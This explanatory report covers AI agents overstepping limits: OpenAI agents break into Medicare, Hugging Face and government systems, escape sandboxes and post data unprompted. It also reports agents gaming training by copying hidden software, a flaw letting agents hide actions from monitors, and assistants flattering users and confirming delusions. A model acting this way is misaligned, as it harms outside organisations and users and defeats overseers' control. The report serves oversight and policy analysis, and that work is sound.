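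It therefore took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office. For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and better monitoring could have shortened that period. The company then knew for 29 days without telling the agency, a delay that a legal duty to report could have prevented. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government, so neither measure would have removed the whole delay.

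Earlier detection might also have helped Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare break-in on the day it happened, it would have had 22 days' warning that its agents could enter an outside organisation's systems when they were refused. But OpenAI did not act decisively on the warning signs it already had, so another might not have changed its decision.

### Technical responses

OpenAI plans changes to training, monitoring and containment. It has good reason to improve training, because it found that it had been rewarding the wrong behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI now intends to penalise cheating during training and to set levels at which staff must step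 in.

The design of the test caused some of the trouble. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and many of these may have been impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were from this unsolved group. Removing impossible tasks would have taken little effort and might have prevented the attack. It would not have helped with the Medicare portal, where an ordinary research request led to a refusal and then to a break-in, because users will always ask for things that an agent cannot properly get.

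In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it supplies to customers also cut its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. Even that lower rate could be dangerous when thousands of agents work at once and share what they find, since hundreds of agents can use one agent's discovery. Developers also have to run some tests without these protections to learn what a model could do in the worst case, so they need monitoring and containment that work when the model misbehaves.

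Before the attack, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI says its present system, in which other AI models read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked this claim. It is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but an alert might not have stopped them, since staff received one in June and let the test continue.

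A new rule may therefore matter more than the new monitors. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had the rule been in force in June, staff would have had to justify continuing. Software can raise the alert and stop the run, but managers must decide that an unexplained alert justifies interrupting expensive research.

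If containment had held, it could have prevented the attack whatever the agents were trying to do. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they shared a service that had one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post of 23 October, describes moving training and testing offline, behind several independent barriers. OpenAI then set its own agents to attack these defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, reached the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The company says it fixed the weaknesses they found.

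Unlike the repair of MCAS, these defences have to withstand methods that nobody has thought of yet, and each new model may be better at finding them. The same exercise is worth repeating with every stronger model, because a good result with one is weak evidence about the next.

### Pauses in training and testing

OpenAI wrote in August that, immediately after the incident, it had paused its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code. It also halted reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also attributes these measures to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability.

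None of this could have prevented the attack, which had already happened, but a pause on 5 July might have. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of the shared service. If it had waited until someone had read and understood the messages, the agents would not have been running on 11 July.

The pauses that followed the Hugging Face attack also failed to prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed other incidents from the summer. In one, agents found access keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another, they took public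 information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to.

This disclosure probably did not cause the pause. OpenAI later said that it had resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause began around 20 September, before the disclosure on 25 September. The company also said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

Pausing work inside a company can prevent harm during testing, which delaying a product's release cannot. A decision about release could not have protected Hugging Face, because most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

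OpenAI's pauses were voluntary, however. Condon quotes President Donald Trump as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to keep its pauses short, just as Boeing had a reason to avoid simulator training. OpenAI still accepted delays, and it said in August that its security work had greatly set back its research.

### Outside investigation

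OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the attack, and the three investigators spent six days at its offices. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 of free model use for the analysis. They obtained more data by asking for it, and they corrected the early reports about the motive.

The investigation's terms left out much that would help prevent another attack. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well the company responded. They looked only briefly at events before 7 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. They also admit that, in some of their judgements, they considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outside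 investigators in future.

A reader on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for these restrictions and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Alaska Airlines door plug failure. The reader thought the law should require such access after sufficiently serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily. That kind of investigation still begins after the harm, but METR has proposed a system that could start earlier, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. AI companies would keep systematic records of their agents' misbehaviour, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's investigation. An investigator who had looked into the internet access in May might have found the message board and the rewards for cheating before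 the research model took part in any cyber test.

Later work by METR and Redwood shows the value of further review. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

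### Reporting duties and hearings

In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. He said that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests. An agent had also broken into a research database at New South Wales's crime statistics office, and Kwon said this monitoring had allowed OpenAI to tell the state government within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). If Kwon's account is right, the company had become much faster at reporting break-ins, but its agents were still getting into government systems.

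The hearing and the documents parliament later obtained made it possible to work out who had known what, and when. Hearings can make it more embarrassing for a company to delay disclosure again, but they cannot prevent an attack that nobody outside the company knows about. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support a law on disclosure. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

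Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explains that companies in Australia can still decide whether to disclose such incidents. In November the government accepted the recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare break-in. It plans to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and to set up a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. The legislation is due in 2027. The announcement did not define what counts as an out-of-control model or set any deadlines.

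That definition will determine whether the law can prevent harm or only speed up the response to it. If companies had to report only when an agent harmed someone else, OpenAI's duty would have begun on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If they had to report any agent that got out of its test environment, the duty would have begun in late May. A regulator would then have had about six weeks to ask questions, but it would also have needed the power to halt a test and staff who could understand the report. Reports can also go unnoticed at first, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did for a day and a half.

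## Slow changes in how people rely on AI assistants

Investigators could date the attack on Hugging Face to the day, but they would find it much harder to date when someone began to rely too heavily on an AI assistant, because that change happens over many conversations, most of which look harmless.

The largest attempt to measure it is Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which proposed measures for whole societies, such as AI's share of economic output. The new study looks at individual users.

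### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them to put economic needs first when they care more about the wildlife, or write a public comment for them that misstates their opinion.

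Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill without being disempowered. Taking advice does not count by itself either. This definition is narrower than that of gradual disempowerment, because a person could see the world accurately, act on their own values and still have no influence over an automated economy.

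A conversation rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of the three harms. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. That control creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses it.

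### How the researchers classified the conversations

Reading 1.5 million private conversations would have been slow and intrusive, so AI models did most of the reading. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm. Finally, the system grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could study the summaries without seeing what any one person had written.

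The table converts the rates in Anthropic's published summary into conversations per million. For instance, the 0.076% rate for severe reality distortion becomes 760 per million.

| Potential harm | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms delusions or invents information | 16,700 | 4,100 | 760 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 14,300 | 4,800 | 480 |
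| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 21,300 | 8,800 | 170 |

Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

The counts of severe cases are less certain than they look. The researchers found that over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but this counts a moderate conversation that Opus rated as severe as agreement. Moderate cases of reality distortion are more than five times as common as severe ones, so if Opus rated one moderate case in ten as severe, those mistakes would account for more than 400 of the 760 severe cases. The first filter also missed around a tenth of the relevant conversations, which lowers the count. It is reasonable to conclude that severe cases are rare, but the true number could be 400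 or 1,000 rather than 760.

The rates also differ widely between topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, according to the paper, though the chart in Anthropic's summary gives about 9.5%. For software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations, the figure was below 1%. A company that checked only its overall average could easily miss a problem in conversations about relationships.

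### What happened in the conversations

Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing with what users already believed than by inventing facts, which was rare. Some users suspected that colleagues or intelligence services were following them and asked whether they were crazy. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and in most groups of such conversations, the users' beliefs became more elaborate as they continued talking.

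Claude often judged people it knew only from the user's account, calling a partner toxic or narcissistic and telling the user to leave. It also wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic interests, sometimes telling them to wait three or four hours before sending them.

Users usually asked for all this and rarely objected to the answers. Claude was often doing what its user wanted, at least at that moment. Many of these conversations would therefore pass a simple test of intent alignment, which doesn't cover whether the user should want what they asked for.

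The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In about 480 conversations per million, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In about 180 per million, users had done something they apparently regretted. Several had sent messages Claude wrote, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude about it.

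### The increase during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers tracked changes using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also rose that summer, then fell towards the end of the year.

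The release of two new Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, can't fully explain the sharp rise that came around the same time. The rise took several months, whereas a change caused only by a new model should have appeared almost at once. People were also having more conversations about risky topics such as relationships, but that can't fully explain the rise either, because the rate rose within those topics too.

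Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. The figures could also have risen because Claude improved. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 rated conversations include 50 troubling ones and 500 complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts those complaints to 200, only 700 rated conversations remain, and the same 50 troubling ones make up about 7% of the total instead of 5%. Sharma and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

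### Users liked the troubling conversations

Conversations of all three kinds with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's advice, or adopted its moral judgement, and regretted it. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

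Ratings like these can affect how a model behaves, because developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will like and then use its scores as a reward. To test whether this encourages the problem, the researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to lead the assistant to take over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and one of Anthropic's standard preference models chose among them. Its choices did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. On this test, the preference model was not causing the problem, but training with it would not solve the problem either.

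### Limits of the Claude data

The researchers did not follow people from one conversation to the next, so the 760 severe cases per million might involve 760 people or a much smaller number who came back every day. The study therefore can't show whether anyone's judgement got worse over months of use, which is the central claim about gradual harm.

It also can't show what caused the beliefs. Someone who already feels persecuted may turn to Claude because friends have stopped listening, and there was no comparison group of similar people who didn't use an assistant. Other research offers some evidence that assistants can cause this kind of harm. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and others, which found that talking to sycophantic models made people less willing to repair real conflicts. That finding is about how people handle a particular quarrel, and a lasting change in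 judgement would be harder to establish.

The data come only from consumer use of Claude. Other assistants have different personalities and attract different people, so the rates could be much higher or lower elsewhere, especially in products designed as companions.

Anthropic was also studying its own product. Its staff led the work, its models rated conversations with its models, and outsiders cannot check the private conversations behind the results. The METR investigators had a similar problem when they used one of OpenAI's models to analyse an attack in which that model had taken part. In Anthropic's favour, it published unflattering findings, and the researchers released their rating instructions so that other companies could repeat the study.

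### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already dealt with a similar but sudden harm. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

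By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. In its early assessment, the company said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Anthropic's later finding about ratings suggests how this could happen, since a model rewarded for thumbs-up ratings may learn to agree with people who are wrong.

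Before release, the update also scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The episode is a small version of Christiano's slow story, with users' approval as the proxy. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

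OpenAI could fix the problem quickly because the harm came with one release and the previous version was still available. The increase in the Claude data had no similar fix. Withdrawing Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 might have helped if those models were partly responsible, but users would still have been in the habit of asking Claude what to do about their relationships.

The GPT-4o update was sudden, but it followed a slow change in how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of even a year earlier. The same update would probably have done less harm when people mostly asked for help with essays. Restoring the old model did not undo anything users had done on the updated model's advice during those five days.

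People noticed the update partly because the change was abrupt. Suppose a company scores sycophancy from 0 to 100 and rejects any new version that scores more than 5 points above the last one. Ten updates that each add 4 points would pass, and the score would rise by 40. If the company compared each version with the original model instead, it would reject the second update. The FAA's rule for new versions of old aircraft had a similar weakness.

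### Endoscopists before and after AI

Evidence of lost skill is easier to find in medicine, where hospitals record how well doctors perform. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer.

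Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the AI was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

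The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At that rate, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be small or very large. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

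It is less clear that AI caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they could not adjust for every difference, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The comparison also had no control group of centres that never introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal differences or other changes over time could explain the result.

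The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. The larger fall could also be partly due to chance, since a centre that happened to have three unusually good months would tend to have a lower rate afterwards.

The harm to patients is uncertain too. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per examination hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which detection rates were 8.1 percentage points higher for doctors using AI than for those without it. A hospital whose AI is always on might therefore do better than before, even if its doctors had lost some unaided skill. The loss would matter most when the software was unavailable or missed something an attentive doctor would have seen.

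### Later studies of lost skill

Two later studies did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is quicker to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

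| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%, so the study does not rule out a loss close to the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary practice during the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases could have hidden some loss of skill.

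The two studies also addressed different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may reduce people's attention while they are using it, but that the effect wears off after they stop. If so, doctors may recover their skills more easily than Sahoo's model of shrinking human capacity assumes.

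The other study followed 53 endoscopists in Japan for three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. This is reassuring about declining skill, but the weaker doctors might have improved if they had practised without AI. The study can't settle this because it did not randomly assign doctors to work without it.

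### Changes to training and testing

Developers could reward a model for what people think of its advice later, instead of how they rate it immediately. For example, an assistant might ask a user a week later whether they were glad to have sent a message it had helped with. This should discourage advice that people regret, but it would do little about false beliefs, because users who adopt them keep giving good ratings. To reduce false beliefs, developers need to test models in conversations where the right answer is to disagree with the user, and reward them for disagreeing.

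Detecting slow changes in how people rely on AI assistants requires longer tests. Anthropic says that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. A developer could simulate a user who returns 50 times with a growing suspicion about a neighbour, and check whether the assistant becomes more agreeable. This would show how the assistant's behaviour changes, but to learn how people change, researchers would have to follow volunteers for months and compare them with people who used the assistant less or not at all.

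Longer tests could also settle a disagreement about memory. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers a user's values might be less likely to distort them, but OpenAI had seen cases where memory worsened the effects of sycophancy.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users liked the new model. Such a rule might have stopped the April update. But Anthropic considers reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient. For example, a user may rely on an assistant to write a break-up message without the assistant flattering anyone.

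A safeguard that interrupts people whenever they seem to rely too much on the assistant could also interrupt many people by mistake. Suppose it caught all 760 severe cases of reality distortion in a million conversations but also interrupted 1% of the others. That would be nearly 10,000 mistaken interruptions, or about 13 for every correct one. A gentle question would be acceptable at that rate, but a refusal would probably drive people away.

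### What employers, professions and regulators can do

A more accurate polyp detector would not preserve doctors' ability to work without one, and might lead them to depend on it more. To preserve that ability, hospitals would have to schedule regular sessions without AI and record how well each doctor performs in them. Doctors might find fewer growths in those sessions, so managers would have to weigh the missed growths against the risk of relying on doctors who cannot manage without the software. The Norwegian results suggest that experienced doctors would miss few additional growths, since their detection rates did not improve with AI.

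Professional bodies can set standards for working with AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers what doctors should know before they adopt AI and how they should maintain competence afterwards. Most office work has no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate, so an employer who wants to know whether staff still catch mistakes would first have to create a measure, for instance by planting errors.

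Some people in the Claude data need help that no developer can provide. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe dependence on Claude, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. An assistant can tell these users to see a therapist, but they need a health service to provide one they can afford.

Competition is another reason for rules. If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them, a company that trains its model to disagree may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A regulator could require every large provider to run the same tests and report the results by topic, and could give independent researchers secure access to the underlying conversations. These measures would cover more than a ban on manipulation would, since most of the users in the Claude study asked for the answers they got. They would also allow comparisons between companies and studies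 that follow consenting users over several years, which developers have little commercial reason to run on their own products.

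## Capability thresholds in company policy and EU law

Most safety rules for advanced AI are based on what a model can do, but people can come to rely too heavily on an assistant that has gained no new ability. These rules use a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra safeguards or a halt are required. For example, a company might promise that once a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will release the model only with filters that block such help. To keep that promise, the company needs a precise definition of the ability, a test that detects it and a safeguard that is ready in time.

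### How a threshold works

In 2023, Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels US laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Its models at the time needed only ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone.

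A model can gain abilities between tests, so Anthropic planned a safety margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It would also set each test to trigger at a sixth of the level it was worried about. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the test would trigger at 100. A model at 99 units would not trigger it, but would be tested again at 396, well before reaching 600.

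The sixfold margin was hard to achieve in practice. In a 2024 review posted on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one subject were not explicitly designed to establish it. The company's methods could not predict the margin with confidence, and the next version of the policy dropped the figure.

Anthropic chose to test a model's underlying ability because someone who stole the model could easily remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. This approach makes sense for weapons knowledge, but the company learns little from it about how a model tends to behave.

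Anthropic's 2023 policy covered only disasters directly caused by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A footnote excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", although Anthropic called these important too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but left out persuasion because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Such capability thresholds would not have stopped the GPT-4o update or Robodebt, because a model needs no dangerous ability to flatter people and Robodebt's software did little more than simple division.

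### The pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement for the British government, calls this perhaps the most notable part of its policy. The company could imagine loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

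By 2025 the exception was much wider. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations to the industry.

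| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use temporary measures of equal strength; failing that, withdraw the model or delete it, and pause training of equally capable ones | Delay highly capable models only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
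| Exception for competitors' behaviour | Extreme emergency | Another developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Part of the main rule |
| Safeguards for later levels | Define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models | Define them before training or releasing a model that needs them | Recommend that developers make a strong argument that risk is low |
| Regular public reporting | Test results where possible | Summaries of reports on abilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

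For now, Anthropic considers a model "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund point out that the company did not lower any safeguard already in use, so the change affects what it will do about stronger models. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

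### Anthropic's reasons

The tests were less decisive than Anthropic had hoped. In May 2025 it introduced ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its models were unlikely to help amateurs make weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later, despite a well-funded controlled trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had expected thresholds to produce evidence that would persuade governments and competitors to act. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that it was instead left in a "zone of ambiguity", while politicians prioritized economic growth and competition.

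Anthropic also concluded that it could not meet the later levels alone. A report by RAND, a research organisation, described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach the protection expected at the next levels within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely. If Anthropic did either while competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reports.

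Whether he is right depends on how competitors would respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that three companies each add 1% a year to the chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses and the others change nothing, the total falls from 3% to 2%. If the others hire its researchers, win its customers and become more careless, and each now adds 1.6%, the total rises to 3.2%. In this example, the pause reduces risk unless it makes the remaining companies at least 50% more dangerous. That is possible, but it is a lot to assume, and nobody has measured the effect.

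Anthropic's third reason concerns incentives. Williams and Freund explain that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would require it to adopt costly safeguards or stop work. Karnofsky felt that this pressure was distorting the company's assessment of risk. Boeing had a similar motive for making MCAS seem unimportant, but after the crashes Congress kept the requirements and gave the regulator more control over who assessed the design. The incentive problem therefore supports using outside testers as much as it supports weakening the promise.

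Anthropic's 2025 policy required a detailed case for safety once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one for automated research. By then, Anthropic had promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models whether or not they reached the old threshold, so part of the requirement remained.

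### The critics' reply

Chris Painter of METR, which helped develop the idea of these policies, liked the emphasis on public reporting. But Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed threshold, a company can find a reason to accept each small increase in danger and never reach a point where it has to stop.

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public criticism and perhaps a regulator's attention, while admitting high risk in a report and justifying the release anyway would probably attract less. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its published reports. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model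 and omits important information.

They still came to view the change more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. The new reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Such models can do harm before any release, as they did at Hugging Face.

Engadget linked the revision to pressure from the Pentagon, which wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Claude. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year, so the pressure probably did not prompt the change, though it could have influenced the timing.

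### Gradual erosion or open revision

Anthropic published each version of the policy with a list of changes, publicly explained why it dropped the pledge, and admitted that some of its original hopes had failed. Karnofsky took personal responsibility for much of the revision. By contrast, Robodebt officials removed a legal warning from the papers that reached Cabinet, and Boeing did not tell the FAA what its own simulator test had shown.

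But Anthropic had been weakening the pledge before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between routine tests from three months to six, and decided that early signs of self-replication should lead to more testing instead of stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its security had to stop. Around that time, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

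Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. The company also made the policy stricter in places, adding a threshold for automated AI research in 2024 and another for weapons in 2025. But the change in the testing interval has something in common with Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. After one round of tests finished three days late, Anthropic judged that the delay posed minimal risk, and the next version of the policy doubled the interval between tests.

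Anthropic therefore removed the pledge openly, but it had already qualified that promise in ways few people noticed. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to think the policy bound Anthropic to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. Someone who compared each version of the policy only with the one before might have accepted every change, as with a series of small updates to a model.

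Anthropic published the changes, but this did not give anyone outside the company the power to refuse them. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose revisions, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's management. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued four more versions, the latest being version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

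### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI reached one of its own thresholds in 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

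OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Crossing the threshold changed the conditions of release and delayed some of the work, partly through a pause in training, but did not prevent the model's public release.

The extra safeguards included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of its tool use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests where people tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

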